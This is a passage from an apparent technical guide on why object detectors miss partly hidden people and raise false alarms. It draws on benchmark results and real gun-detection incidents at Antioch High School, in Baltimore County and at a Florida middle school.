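- partial occlusion, where a different kind of object hides part of the target;
- crowding, where objects of the same class hide parts of one another, like people in a queue;
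- cropping, where the edge of the image cuts the object off;
- no line of sight, where the object is behind a wall, inside a bag or outside every camera's view.

Partial occlusion, crowding and cropping leave some evidence in the image, so a better detector may still find the object. If the camera has no line of sight to the object, the image contains no evidence of it, and only a camera in another position or a different kind of sensor can help.

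### How missing parts lower the score

A detector learns to recognise a person from features that usually appear together, such as a head above shoulders above legs. If an object hides the legs, the detector has less evidence and its confidence score tends to fall. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of pedestrian detectors trained on street scenes, found that hiding any of the body joints significantly raised the miss rate. A typical case was someone behind a low, wide obstacle such as a car, with only their head and upper body visible. A hospital bed or a loaded pallet hides much the same parts.

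The obstacle also adds its own features, so the feature-map cells near a worker half hidden by cardboard boxes describe both the worker and the cardboard. If the boxes reach the worker's chest, the centre of a full-body bounding box lies on cardboard. A detector that predicts each object from the cells near its centre then has to infer a person from cells that mostly describe cardboard. It often still detects the worker, because each cell also draws on a wider area around it, but the detection gets a lower score.

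The edge of the image can cut off part of an object, but unlike an obstacle, it adds no features of its own. The baseline detector in *DensePed-Lite* (2026), a paper on detecting people in crowds, responded weakly or not at all to some partly visible people at image edges and behind obstacles. Bayzidi and colleagues' finding that cropping had no effect, described earlier, is only weak evidence against this. Cropping is usually brief for people who are moving. Someone 50 cm wide who walks into the image at 1.5 m/s is partly cut off for about a third of a second. A person lying half outside the image stays cropped, so a monitored zone should end well inside the image edge.

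Some apparent misses come from how people label hidden objects. *CrowdHuman* (2018), a collection of crowd photographs, has three boxes for each person, marking the head, the visible part and the full body, including what is hidden. If 40% of a person is visible and the detector draws a tight box round that part, the IoU with the full-body label is at most 0.4. This is below the usual pass mark, so a test counts a miss and a false alarm, although the detection would have set off a site's alarm.

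### When suppression deletes a real person

In a crowd, the detector can find two people correctly and then delete one. Suppose two workers stand almost in line with the camera, and the detector draws a box 50 pixels wide around each, with the boxes equal in height and one shifted sideways by 15 pixels. The boxes share a width of 35 pixels and together cover 65, so their IoU is 35/65, or 0.54. Non-maximum suppression with a limit of 0.5 treats them as duplicates and deletes the one with the lower score, so the site's software counts one person. The deleted box is usually that of the worker behind, of whom only a strip 15 pixels wide is visible.

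For two boxes of width w, shifted by s, the IoU is (w − s) / (w + s). Both boxes survive a limit of t only if

s ≥ w × (1 − t) / (1 + t)

With a limit of 0.5, the two workers have to be at least 17 pixels apart, a third of a box width, for the detector to keep both boxes. Raising the limit to 0.7 reduces this to 9 pixels, so the detector keeps the second worker's box. But it also keeps two boxes around the same person if they are 9 pixels apart, so the site gets more double counts.

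Tests on uncrowded images barely show this fault. *WiderPerson* (2019), a dataset of crowded scenes, averages 2.15 pairs of people per image whose boxes overlap with an IoU above 0.5. CityPersons, a widely used pedestrian benchmark of street scenes, averages fewer than one such pair.

One remedy is to compare smaller boxes, such as those around heads. If each worker's head is 15 pixels wide, a shift of 15 pixels leaves the two head boxes side by side with no overlap. Heads also tend to stay visible in a crowd when legs don't. *Semantic Head Enhanced Pedestrian Detection in a Crowd* (2019) is one of the methods that use heads for this reason. Using heads can't help with a person whose head is behind a shelf.

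Detectors of the DETR family remove the suppression step. Training matches each labelled object to exactly one prediction and counts any other prediction for that object as an error. The predictions also exchange information inside the network, so the network can learn to give duplicates low scores without a fixed rule about overlap. The detector can then keep the boxes for both workers in the example.

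Removing non-maximum suppression doesn't recover the evidence that an obstacle hides, and crowding can also blur two people together before the detector produces any boxes. In *DensePed-Lite*'s crowd images, the baseline detector's response tended to merge neighbouring people into one diffuse blob. The paper also shows examples where a small D-FINE model, a DETR-family detector that doesn't use suppression, misses people that the new detector finds. The developers chose those examples to promote their own method, so the examples are weak evidence about which detector is better, but they show that a detector without suppression can still miss people in crowds.

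### How misses rise as less of a person shows

The standard measurements come from *CityPersons* (2017), which added pedestrian labels to 5,000 street images, mostly from German cities. Each person has a full-body box and a box for the visible part, so the ratio of the boxes' areas gives the visible share. Fewer than 30% of the pedestrians are fully visible, compared with more than 60% in Caltech, the older benchmark.

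Researchers score detectors on it by log-average miss rate, which is the geometric average of the miss rates at nine thresholds, ranging from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) collects published results for people at least 50 pixels tall. The table shows four of the detectors, from 2019 to 2022.

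| Detector | At least 90% visible | 65–90% visible | Less than 65% visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSP (2019) | 7.3% | 10.4% | 49.3% |
| APD (2020) | 5.8% | 8.3% | 46.6% |
| BGCNet (2020) | 6.1% | 8.0% | 43.9% |
| F2DNet (2022) | – | – | 32.6% |

The miss rate rises by only a few percentage points when up to a third of a person is hidden, but it is about five times as high once more than a third is hidden.

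Most papers report their main result on the "reasonable" subset, which leaves out people who are more than 35% hidden. Feifel and colleagues object that this can exclude a person standing directly in front of the car while including many distant people on the pavement. They sorted the 2,549 people in their test by cause of occlusion. Other people hid 438 of them, objects or the image edge hid 364, and a mixture hid 130, so over a third were substantially hidden. A buyer should ask which subset a CityPersons figure covers. They should also ask how "heavy" occlusion is defined, because it means more than 70% hidden in *CrowdHuman* but often 35% to 80% hidden in CityPersons papers.

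The gap still appears in *Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues, 2026), which trained YOLOv8x, a large YOLO model from 2023, on the driving dataset KITTI. The model missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians and 27% of those labelled as largely occluded. KITTI grades occlusion in broad levels, so these results can't be placed exactly in the table above.

In *GateTrace*, He, Yu and Wong (2026) measured the effect of occlusion over whole video sequences. Their system for counting people in the entrance tunnels of a football stadium had recorded 103 of 129 crossings by clearly visible people but only 40 of 138 by people who were mostly hidden. To find out why, they used MOT20, a set of crowd videos in which each person is labelled from frame to frame. They drew virtual lines across the scene and checked whether each system reported every crossing, by the right person, in the right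 direction and at about the right time. The systems in the table all use the YOLOX detector but differ in the tracker, the software that links boxes from successive frames into a path.

| Share of the person visible | OC-SORT | ByteTrack | Tuned YOLOX system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 25% | 19% | 33% | 43% |
| 25–50% | 56% | 72% | 82% |
| 50–75% | 79% | 88% | 93% |
| At least 75% | 93% | 95% | 97% |

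These figures are shares of crossings reported on two videos with 3,948 crossings. They are not detection rates for single frames, since reporting a crossing requires a usable path on both sides of the line. Some of the labelled crossings are uncertain because labellers had to guess where hidden feet were. When two researchers watched a sample of 34 crossings by mostly hidden people, both initially confirmed only 18. ByteTrack missed eight of those 18 but none of the 18 confirmed crossings by clearly visible people, so bad labels don't explain the gap.

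### Training detectors to cope with hidden parts

Part-based detectors score the head, torso and legs separately and then combine the scores, so a clear head and shoulders can make up for hidden legs. Later networks, such as the one in *Mask-Guided Attention Network for Occluded Pedestrian Detection* (2019), learn something similar through attention, which gives more weight to the features of visible parts. Another approach is to cover parts of people in the training images, so that the network can't rely on the legs always being visible.

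F2DNet, the newest detector in Feifel and colleagues' comparison, had the lowest miss rate for heavily hidden people, at 32.6%. Newer detectors weren't always better, though. Cascade R-CNN, a design from 2018, missed 36.9%, while the other seven with a published figure missed between 43.9% and 53.3%. The choice of detector clearly matters, but an improvement on one benchmark may not carry over to other places. Onyenweaku and colleagues tried three remedies. Covering parts of people in training raised AP on KITTI's hard cases by 4.1 points but didn't improve results on CityPersons. Adding an estimated depth map to the input made the detector less accurate. An attention module didn't help outside the training data, but they trained that version only once and don't claim that attention fails in general.

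### High confidence in the wrong object

A low confidence score would at least be a useful warning if it reliably meant that something was blocking the object. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (Yuanzhi He, July 2026) tested whether robots can rely on this warning. For example, a robot told to pick up a soup can might look from one position, accept the detection if the score is high, and move its camera only if the score is low.

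The main experiment used simulated scenes of 224 by 224 pixels. The target was a soup can, a milk carton or a can of tomato sauce, and 3, 6, 9 or 12 other food items formed a wall between it and the camera. Each combination of target and number of items had 25 random scenes. The simulator records which object every pixel belongs to, so the target's visibility could be measured without a detector. A target counted as visible if at least 40 of its pixels showed, which is about the area of a 6 by 6 patch.

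The detector was Grounding DINO, the open-vocabulary, DETR-family model from the astronaut tests. It received the target's name as input.

| Items in front | Scenes with the target visible | Average confidence | Scenes with a score above 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 0.40 | 95% |
| 6 | 100% | 0.39 | 97% |
| 9 | 67% | 0.39 | 95% |
| 12 | 12% | 0.40 | 92% |

Grounding DINO's score didn't change even when the target was hidden in most scenes. In the 12-item scenes where the target was hidden, the detector still reported it 91% of the time because it put its box on similar objects nearby. The share of its confident boxes that matched the target fell from 29% with three items in front to zero with 12. The 29% was already low because the box often enclosed the whole group of objects instead of a single can.

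Two other models did somewhat better. As the wall grew, the average score fell from 0.12 to 0.04 for OWLv2, another open-vocabulary detector, and from 0.25 to 0.05 for SAM 3, which outlines objects instead of boxing them. But their confident detections also went from always matching the target to never matching it. With a threshold low enough to keep 95% of the visible targets, OWLv2 reported the target in 95% of the most heavily blocked scenes.

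Clutter alone could also lower the score. When many similar food items ringed the target without blocking the view, the share of scenes where Grounding DINO's score passed the threshold fell from 100% to about 40%. By contrast, the score stayed high when the target was hidden.

The result held for nine kinds of food in random arrangements. Cream cheese, which was never visible from the fixed camera, scored about 0.60 on average, while ketchup, visible in 88% of its scenes, scored about 0.39. A second simulator with household objects gave similar results.

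The confidence score was more informative on real video. Yuanzhi He tested Grounding DINO on 40 clips from DAVIS, a set of videos in which people have outlined the main object in each frame. The detector's average confidence fell from 0.73 when the object was fully visible to 0.53 when its visible area was less than 30% of its usual size in the clip. It still reported the object in 99% of the 138 frames below that 30% threshold, but 94% of the boxes it drew in them did not match the object.

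That last number may exaggerate the problem. Six of the clips had no second object of the same class to confuse the detector, yet its box still matched in only 8% of the hidden frames. The reference outlines cover only the visible part of an object, so a reasonable box around the whole object could have failed the overlap test. An object can also shrink in the image because it moves away, even when nothing blocks it.

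Moving the camera solved most of the problem in simulation. With 12 items in front, the best of 24 camera positions showed the target in every scene, an improvement of 88 percentage points. Measured by Grounding DINO's scores, the improvement was only 8 points, because the detector had already reported finding the target from the first position. In another 40 scenes, software used outlines and distances to locate the soup can. It produced a position in 5% of scenes from the fixed view. When it chose and combined three good views, it produced a position in every scene, but only 58% of those positions were within 10 cm of the can.

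These are mostly small, simulated images, and cans that differ only in their labels are hard to tell apart at that size. The test also required finding one particular object among similar ones, whereas a warehouse alarm that stops a truck for any person doesn't have to distinguish between people. But if one worker is in view and another is behind a pallet, a confident detection of the first is not evidence that the aisle is otherwise empty.

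### No line of sight: the Antioch High School shooting

Gun-detection software at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, raised no alert before a shooting there on 22 January 2025. A 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria, killed a 16-year-old student, injured others and then killed himself. The software, made by the American company Omnilert, searches video from existing security cameras for visible guns.

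Omnilert says the software didn't malfunction. In a statement published in WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, the company said the school ran the software on about a quarter of its cameras. Only one of these was in the cafeteria, and it pointed at a different part of the room. Omnilert also said it understood that the student had kept the gun hidden until he started shooting.

The school district's explanation varied. Shortly after the shooting, a spokesman blamed the location and the positions of the cameras, according to Gizmodo's *School’s AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting*. WPLN News later reported that the district said the shooter was too far from the cameras. The difference matters because a longer lens or a larger input might help with a distant gun that is in view, but no detector can find a gun that its camera never records. Omnilert's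 account is more detailed and describes a failure of coverage, but the company is now defending itself in court.

When police arrived, the software did detect their guns, including on the cafeteria camera. The system was therefore running, but these detections don't show how well it would have recognised the student's pistol.

Running the software on every camera might have produced an alert, but probably not an early one. The student fired ten shots in 17 seconds, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*. Omnilert's chief executive told Fox Business, in *Omnilert CEO talks AI and school safety*, that the software typically detects a visible weapon in under a second and then sends the image to people to check. If the student took out the gun only as the shooting began, people would have been checking the image during the attack.

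Antonyous Henin, a student whom the gunman shot in the arm, sued Omnilert and the installer, System Integrations, on 1 May 2026. The complaint, as quoted in NDTV's *US School Shooting Survivor Sues AI Gun Detection Company*, alleges that Omnilert knew or should have known of limits due to camera placement, distance, angle, lighting and the visibility of the weapon. It accuses Omnilert of defective design, failure to warn and misleading marketing, including the promise to detect guns "before a shot is fired". It accuses System Integrations of negligently setting up and positioning the cameras.

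Security Business' *AI Gun Detection on Trial* (2026), a legal analysis from September, treats the outcome as open and considers the failure-to-warn claim perhaps the most consequential. Omnilert could lose on that claim even if the software worked exactly as designed. WPLN News reported that the company had yet to answer the complaint in court. (A separate suit from November 2026 concerns a false gun alert from Omnilert's system at a school in Maryland, as Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?*)

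The district has since put the software on more cameras and added a second detection system, from the company Evolv, in its middle and high schools. Omnilert told Undark that it now recommends running detection on all eligible cameras where feasible. A buyer can avoid the same gap by marking on a floor plan what each camera running the detector can view, because the number of cameras doesn't show how much of the floor they cover.

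### Raising the camera and adding viewpoints

A higher camera looks over obstacles. Suppose an obstacle of height b stands a distance x in front of a person, and the camera is at height h, a distance d from the person along the floor. The line from the camera over the top of the obstacle continues downward and meets the person at a height of

b − (h − b) × x / (d − x)

Everything below that point is hidden. For a worker 1.7 m tall standing 1 m behind a stack 1.2 m high, the hidden share of their height is:

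| Camera height | Worker 5 m away | Worker 10 m away |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 44% | 59% |
| 6 m | 0% | 39% |

In the CityPersons results, misses rose steeply once more than about a third of a person was hidden. By that rough guide, the 3 m camera has trouble at both distances and the 6 m camera only at the longer one. Tall racking is harder to see over. A 2 m obstacle still hides 92% of the worker from the 6 m camera at 10 m and 59% at 5 m. Raising a camera also puts somewhat fewer pixels on a person, and at close range it shows the head and shoulders instead of the familiar side view.

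A higher camera also helps with crowding, because people standing one behind the other appear farther apart in the picture when the camera looks down on them. Their boxes then overlap less, so suppression deletes fewer of them.

A second camera works best on the other side of the obstacle. Two cameras on the same wall have nearly the same blind areas behind a row of pallets, whereas cameras on opposite walls each cover much of what the other can't. Yuanzhi He's robot could pick the best of 24 positions for each scene, but in a warehouse with two fixed cameras, somebody in a narrow gap between two stacks may be hidden from both. The alarm should go off if either camera detects a person, because requiring both to agree or averaging their results could discard a detection from the only camera with a clear view.

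### Following people through gaps

A tracker can follow a person through a brief occlusion by using their last position and speed to predict where they will reappear. If a worker walks behind a post, for example, the tracker can continue the same path when they come out the other side. It can also use low-scoring boxes, as ByteTrack does. A box scoring 0.15 in an empty area might be noise, but it is probably real if it lies exactly where a worker is expected.

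The length of each gap matters more than the total time out of view. He and colleagues deleted half of the labelled boxes from the crowd videos and fed the rest to their tuned system. The system still reported 89.6% of crossings when the deletions were scattered over time, but about 22% when they came in continuous stretches. Part of the drop came from a rule in the test that discarded the record of which side of the line a person was on after a gap of more than half a second. Real obstacles can easily cause longer gaps, since a person 50 cm wide who walks at 1.5 m/s behind a stack 2 m wide is completely hidden for a full second.

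Extending the memory is also risky, because the person may stop or turn round while out of view. After two seconds at walking speed, they could be anywhere within 3 m of where they disappeared. In a crowd, the tracker may then attach the old path to somebody else, as the researchers observed in the stadium.

A site also can't recover many hidden people by loosening the later checks. In the *GateTrace* tests, 47% to 79% of the missed crossings by mostly hidden people had either no box that could be linked to the person or no path that crossed the line. For BASE, the system that found the most of these crossings, removing all the later checks recovered 13 more out of 180, but the share of its reports that matched a labelled crossing fell from about 96% to 77%. BASE also used later frames to fill in earlier gaps, which a live alarm can't do.

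When a mistake could injure someone, the software can treat the hidden area as occupied. If a worker goes behind a stack and nobody comes out, the truck stays stopped or slow until a camera detects the worker leaving or a person confirms that the area is clear. The software then doesn't have to guess where the worker is. This method causes unnecessary stops whenever the detector misses someone leaving, and it doesn't protect a worker who was already behind the stack when the system started.

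### Reporting a blocked view

If a pallet blocks the camera, the detector may output no bounding boxes, just as it would for an empty aisle. Glare and darkness can have the same effect. The site's software can add a third state, "view blocked", to "object detected" and "no object detected", so that a truck or a member of staff doesn't proceed as if the aisle were clear.

Permanent blind areas are easier to handle, because staff can mark them on the floor plan when they install the camera. For temporary ones, the software can compare the current picture with a reference picture of the empty scene, or look for fixed landmarks such as painted marks along an aisle. If three marks disappear for a minute and no detected person is blocking them, something else probably is. Moving shadows and changing light can cause errors when the software compares pictures, so the landmarks need to be easy to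 recognise. The brightness and sharpness checks described earlier don't reliably detect a blocked view, because a pallet close to the camera can look bright and sharp.

Software can also estimate whether a person it has detected is partly hidden. Onyenweaku and colleagues compare two estimates of the person's distance. The first uses the height of the detection box and assumes a typical adult. The second is the distance to the nearest surface inside the box, according to a network that estimates the distance of every pixel. For a visible pedestrian in one KITTI image, the two estimates were 10.5 m and 10.7 m. For a hidden one they were 20.8 m and 13.6 m, because the nearest surface belonged to the object in front.

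The method needs no special training or occlusion labels. Given a heavily hidden pedestrian and a fully visible one, it ranked the hidden pedestrian as more occluded about 91% of the time. A truck could slow down near a heavily hidden pedestrian, since the detector is likely to lose them in the next frames.

The assumption about height could cause errors on a factory floor, because a worker in full view who crouches to 65% of their standing height produces the same mismatch as the hidden pedestrian in the example. The method also works only on people the detector has found, so it gives no warning about the 27% of largely occluded pedestrians that YOLOv8x missed. For people the detector misses, a site still depends on knowing which parts of the floor the camera can't see.

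## Why does a detector report things that are not there?

False alarms usually happen because something harmless resembles the target. A detector may label a coat on a hook as a person, or a phone in someone's hand as a gun. These look-alikes cause the most trouble when the target is rare, such as a weapon, because nearly everything the cameras record is harmless.

### When several objects fit the same pixels

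At 10 m from the earlier example camera, a metre spans 32 pixels in the shrunken frame, so a 15 by 7 cm phone covers about 5 by 2 pixels and an 18 by 13 cm pistol about 6 by 4. A hand hides part of either object, and the dark patch that remains could be a phone, a wallet, a drill or a pistol.

Much larger objects can be just as ambiguous from far away. *DASH* (2025), a study of how vision-language models report absent objects, notes that a house and a barn are nearly impossible to tell apart in a low-resolution aerial picture.

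The score a detector gives an ambiguous patch depends on the mix of objects in its training pictures. Suppose half of the hand-held objects in a training set are guns, and one kind of patch occurs nine times as often among the guns as among the other objects. A network that has learned this perfectly gives the patch a score of 0.9, which is correct for the training pictures. But if only one in a million hand-held objects in a school is a gun, the chance that the patch is a gun is about nine in a million. The detector can't adjust its score, because nothing in the picture shows how rare guns are in the school.

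### Misleading textures and surroundings

Detectors use any feature that helped predict the label in training, including surface texture and nearby objects. In the OOD-CV tests described earlier, both detectors scored lower when objects had unfamiliar textures, so texture probably helps them recognise objects. A harmless object with a familiar texture, such as a black tool with the metallic shine of a gun barrel, can therefore cause a false alarm.

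A hand beside an unclear shape can also cause a false detection. Phones, cups and guns often appear in people's hands in photographs, so the hand can raise the score for all three classes. This is possible because each cell of the network's feature maps contains information from an area larger than the object.

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, tested how much an object's surroundings affect detection. They cut an object out of one COCO photograph, pasted it into another and ran COCO-trained detectors on the result. When they moved an elephant around a picture of a living room, a version of Faster R-CNN often missed the elephant and once labelled it as a chair. It also stopped detecting a cup and some books and relabelled a chair as a couch, even though the elephant didn't touch any of them.

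Some of the changes in the detector's output were false alarms. In one scene, the detector reported a kite, a knife or a phone that it hadn't reported before, depending on where the researchers had pasted a bear. In another, it labelled the bottom of a partly hidden plant near a person's hand as a cup or a handbag.

YOLOv3 labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. To find which pixels caused the error, the researchers first blacked out everything outside the cat's box, but the label didn't change. When they also blacked out the pixels inside the box that didn't belong to the cat, the label became "cat". Filling the area outside the box with random noise then changed it to "dog". The label therefore depended on the background both inside and outside the box.

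To measure how often this happens, Rosenfeld and colleagues moved pasted objects across 29 images in small steps and checked whether the boxes for the original objects stayed the same. By a fairly loose standard, the boxes changed at 20.6% of positions. The figure was 4.5% among positions where the pasted object covered none of the original objects. Both figures include lost and altered boxes, and pasted objects have unnaturally sharp edges, so the results don't measure a real camera's false-alarm rate.

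Non-maximum suppression may explain some of the changes far from the pasted object. If the object makes one box disappear, a neighbouring box that the first had suppressed can reappear, and may in turn suppress another.

### Unfamiliar backgrounds

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) studied backgrounds using camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph wildlife when they sense heat or movement. They trained networks on pictures from 10 places in the American Southwest, then tested them on pictures from other days at the same places and from nine new places with similar animals.

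| Test | Same places | New places |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong species, using the whole picture | 19% | 41% |
| Wrong species, using only the area around the animal | 8% | 20% |
| Detector's mAP, single frames | 77% | 70–71% |
| Detector's mAP, short sequences of frames | 85–86% | 84–85% |

Cropping the picture to the animal removed about half of the errors, but the error rate at new places was still more than double the rate at the old places. The background could be the reason, but so could lighting and camera position, which also differed. Using all the pictures from the old places instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy on cropped animals at new places only from 80.6% to 83.4%.

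The detectors generalized to new places much better than the classifiers did, but at a threshold low enough for 95% recall, their precision was only 1%, or 99 false alarms for every correct detection. A site that lowers its threshold to catch nearly every target could have a similar problem.

### Objects that are not on the class list

If a detector's fixed list of classes doesn't include clarinets, it can only score a clarinet as background or as one of the classes on the list.

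Some detectors score an object relative to a fixed list of classes, so a high score for "gun" means only that the object looks more like a gun than like the other classes on the list. These detectors raise the number e to the power of each class's raw score, then divide each result by the total so that the final scores add up to 1. Suppose a clarinet gets a raw score of 3 for "gun", 1 for "phone" and 0 for "background". The powers are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the final score for "gun" is 20.1/23.8, or 0.84. If the list also had a "clarinet" class with a raw score of 5, its power would be 148.4 and the final score for "gun" would drop to 0.12.

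Many YOLO models score each class separately, so an object can get a low score for all of them. But the network learns to give low scores only to the kinds of things that appeared as background in training. A clarinet that looks more like a gun than like any of that background can still get a high score for "gun". *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), an overview of these models, warns that confident YOLO detections can be wrong when the images differ from the training data.

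### Posters, screens, mannequins and mirrors

A poster of a person can produce almost the same pixels as a real person, because the camera records both as a flat image. Detectors don't always report a depiction as the real object, though. In the tests for *DASH*, the open-vocabulary detector OWLv2 failed to recognise comic and plush mice as mice.

Since a poster stays in one place, staff can set the software to ignore that part of the frame. The software may then miss a real person standing in front of the poster, so it is safer to discard only boxes that closely match the poster's position and size. People on a television screen are harder to filter out because they move and change size, so moving the screen or turning the camera is usually easier.

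A mannequin is solid, so a second camera or a distance sensor also detects something shaped like a person. A thermal camera can help, because an unheated mannequin is at room temperature. Some uses don't require telling a mannequin from a person. For example, the night tests of cars described earlier depended on cars braking for a mannequin.

A person's reflection moves like a real person because it is the image of one. Someone standing 2 m in front of a flat wall mirror appears to be 2 m behind it, so software that places people on a floor plan can discard anyone who appears to be inside or behind the wall. Before using this filter, staff should check whether the mirror gives the camera its only view of someone round a corner. Thermal cameras also pick up reflections, and Drahanský and colleagues list infrared reflections as a disadvantage of the system they installed in the Prague museum.

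### Why rare targets make nearly every alert false

A site with 100 cameras, each running at 10 frames per second, produces 86.4 million frames a day. If the detector raises a false alarm in one frame per million, the site gets about 86 false alarms a day.

As explained earlier, the same detector has lower precision when its targets are rare. Suppose a gun really appears in view once a year, and the detector has a 90% chance of reporting it:

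| False alarms | Per day | Per year | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per million frames | 86 | 31,536 | 0.003% |
| 1 per 100 million frames | 0.86 | 315 | 0.3% |
| 1 per 10 billion frames | 0.0086 | 3 | 22% |

Most alerts are false even at one false alarm per 10 billion frames. Merging repeated alarms helps, because a look-alike that stays in view for three seconds can cause false alarms in 30 frames in a row. If every false alarm lasted that long, merging would reduce the 86 a day to about three, or some 1,050 a year. Staff would still get more than a thousand false alerts for each real one.

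Benchmarks measure such low rates poorly because people usually choose the pictures for the objects in them. Adding empty pictures helps only if there are enough. If a detector raises no false alarms on 5,000 unrelated empty frames, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 5,000, at 95% confidence. At 86.4 million frames a day, that would be almost 52,000 daily false alarms. To show a rate below one per million, the detector would have to process about three million unrelated empty frames without a false alarm. A few days of video from a single corridor wouldn't be enough, because successive frames from one camera are nearly identical.

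### The crisp packet in Baltimore County

Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use Omnilert's gun-detection software. At 7:04 pm on 20 October 2025, it sent an alert about Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student who had a packet of Doritos. He and three other students were waiting for a lift outside Kenwood High School after football practice.

According to the students' complaint, as described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, the alert had a confidence rating of 90%, and Omnilert's monitoring team approved and forwarded it. Two school safety officials and a police sergeant then recognised the crisps and cancelled the alert within two minutes.

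That should have ended the matter, because other administrators receive alerts and cancellations only for awareness, according to an update from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025). But at 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's assigned police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first police officer arrived at 7:23.

According to the complaint described in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), at least six police cars then pulled up, and eight officers ran towards the students, several with guns drawn. The officers allegedly ordered the four boys to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them, but found no weapon.

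Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education published its findings in November 2025. According to the Baltimore Banner, the investigators attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand rather than to the packet itself. They said his hand was near his hip, holding an item that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. Omnilert instead attributed the alert to the way light fell on the packet and to other problems with the image. When police showed Allen the picture, he disagreed that the packet looked like a gun.

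Both explanations are plausible, since shape, shine and a hand can all raise the detector's score. One way to find out which mattered more would be to run the detector on copies of the frame with the packet or the hand blanked out, as Rosenfeld and colleagues did with the cat.

The investigators also examined why the cancellation failed to stop the police. Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and 10 from the police. The principal opened it from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the picture. She told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds. The investigators found that zooming in on a phone could cause users to miss the cancellation. They also couldn't verify that staff had received the in-person training the district described, because they received no attendance logs. They recommended reviewing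 how many people get alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and holding training twice a year. The district said it would adopt the recommendations.

The Inspector General found no racial bias, reasoning that the software analyzes moving objects and doesn't use race or gender. Allen and his friends are all Black, and his grandfather still believes that race played a part. A detector can make more errors for one group without using race as an input, for example if a dark object has less contrast against dark skin. Comparing false-alarm rates between groups would therefore provide stronger evidence.

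Since 2023, the district's staff had received thousands of alerts, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* describes the other 99% as false positives, but a correct alert can also need no call, such as one about a security officer's own gun. The students' lawyer puts false positives at 12 a day, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*. Across the county's 9,500 cameras, that is about one per camera every two years, so a detector can seem very reliable at any one camera and still produce false alerts every day across a district.

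The four students sued on 17 November 2026. They accuse Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal, a school safety official and police officers of violating their rights, and also allege negligence and false arrest. They want damages and a ban on the district's use of the software until its training and procedures improve. According to WMAR-2 News, the students claim in the lawsuit that the principal overrode the cancellation, which conflicts with her account that she hadn't noticed it. They also claim the officers had the picture but didn't review it before drawing their guns. No court has ruled on the allegations. The school system and the police declined to comment on the lawsuit.

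In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, published soon after the incident, Omnilert said the system had "operated as designed" by sending a possible threat to people for review. After the lawsuit, the company apologised for the students' fear and said that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled. It still defended sending anything that could be a gun for review, arguing that missing a real gun would be the worst outcome.

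### The clarinet in Florida

In *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, Jacobs reports that ZeroEyes gun-detection software flagged a student carrying a clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. Analysts at ZeroEyes' own monitoring centre review such images and must confirm an alert before they notify the school or the police. They confirmed this false alarm, and the school went into a "code red" lockdown while administrators and police responded.

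The principal told parents there had been no threat and asked them to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon at school. This suggests that the student may have held the clarinet like a gun. If so, the analysts were looking at the same misleading pose that the software had flagged. A person who sees only one still image may have too little information to correct the detector's mistake.

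ZeroEyes told Undark that it has identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns. Jacobs reports that the school district pays $250,000 for its subscription but has declined to disclose whether the system has ever stopped an actual threat. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, mentions another district where an AI system identified six real firearms. These finds suggest that such systems can detect real guns, but they don't show how often alerts are false or how many guns the software misses.

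### Training on look-alikes

Operators can save a detector's false alarms and add them to its training set, either as background or as a separate class. In the clarinet example, adding a class lowered the score for "gun" from 0.84 to 0.12. This adds no delay, because the detector still runs only once per frame.

Adding look-alike objects to the training set can cause misses if the pictures lack detail. Suppose a certain blurred patch is equally common among guns and phones, and the training set contains as many phones as guns. A well-trained network then gives the patch a gun score of 0.5. If developers add phones until there are ten for every gun, the score falls to 1/11, or 0.09. With a threshold of 0.25, the detector stops reporting phones that look like this, but it also misses real guns that do. Images that capture the object in more pixels would help avoid this trade-off.

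Sites can't collect every look-alike in advance. Omnilert has claimed that its software distinguishes guns from phones, hand tools and common office objects, but a packet of crisps still caused an alert.

Some training methods try to teach a detector to reject unknown objects in general. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) reports a test of one such method, VOS, using Faster R-CNN trained on driving scenes. Compared with the standard detector, VOS rejected 63% more unknown objects but also drew 25% more boxes around them. If the standard detector drew 100 boxes around unknown objects and rejected 40, it would leave 60 false alarms. VOS would draw 125, reject 65 and also leave 60. VOS therefore reduces false alarms only if the standard detector already rejects more than about 40% of the boxes it draws around unknown objects.

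### Requiring several frames

Software can wait to accept an object until the detector has reported it in, say, three of the last five frames. This works well against random flicker. If a false box appears in 1% of frames, independently each time, the chance of three or more in five frames is about 1 in 100,000.

Unlike random flicker, a look-alike that stays in view can cause the same error in frame after frame. In one camera-trap sequence, Beery and colleagues' classifier labelled a bobcat as a domestic cat in all three pictures, with an average confidence of 0.82. A crisp packet held at the same angle for a second could also pass the three-frame test.

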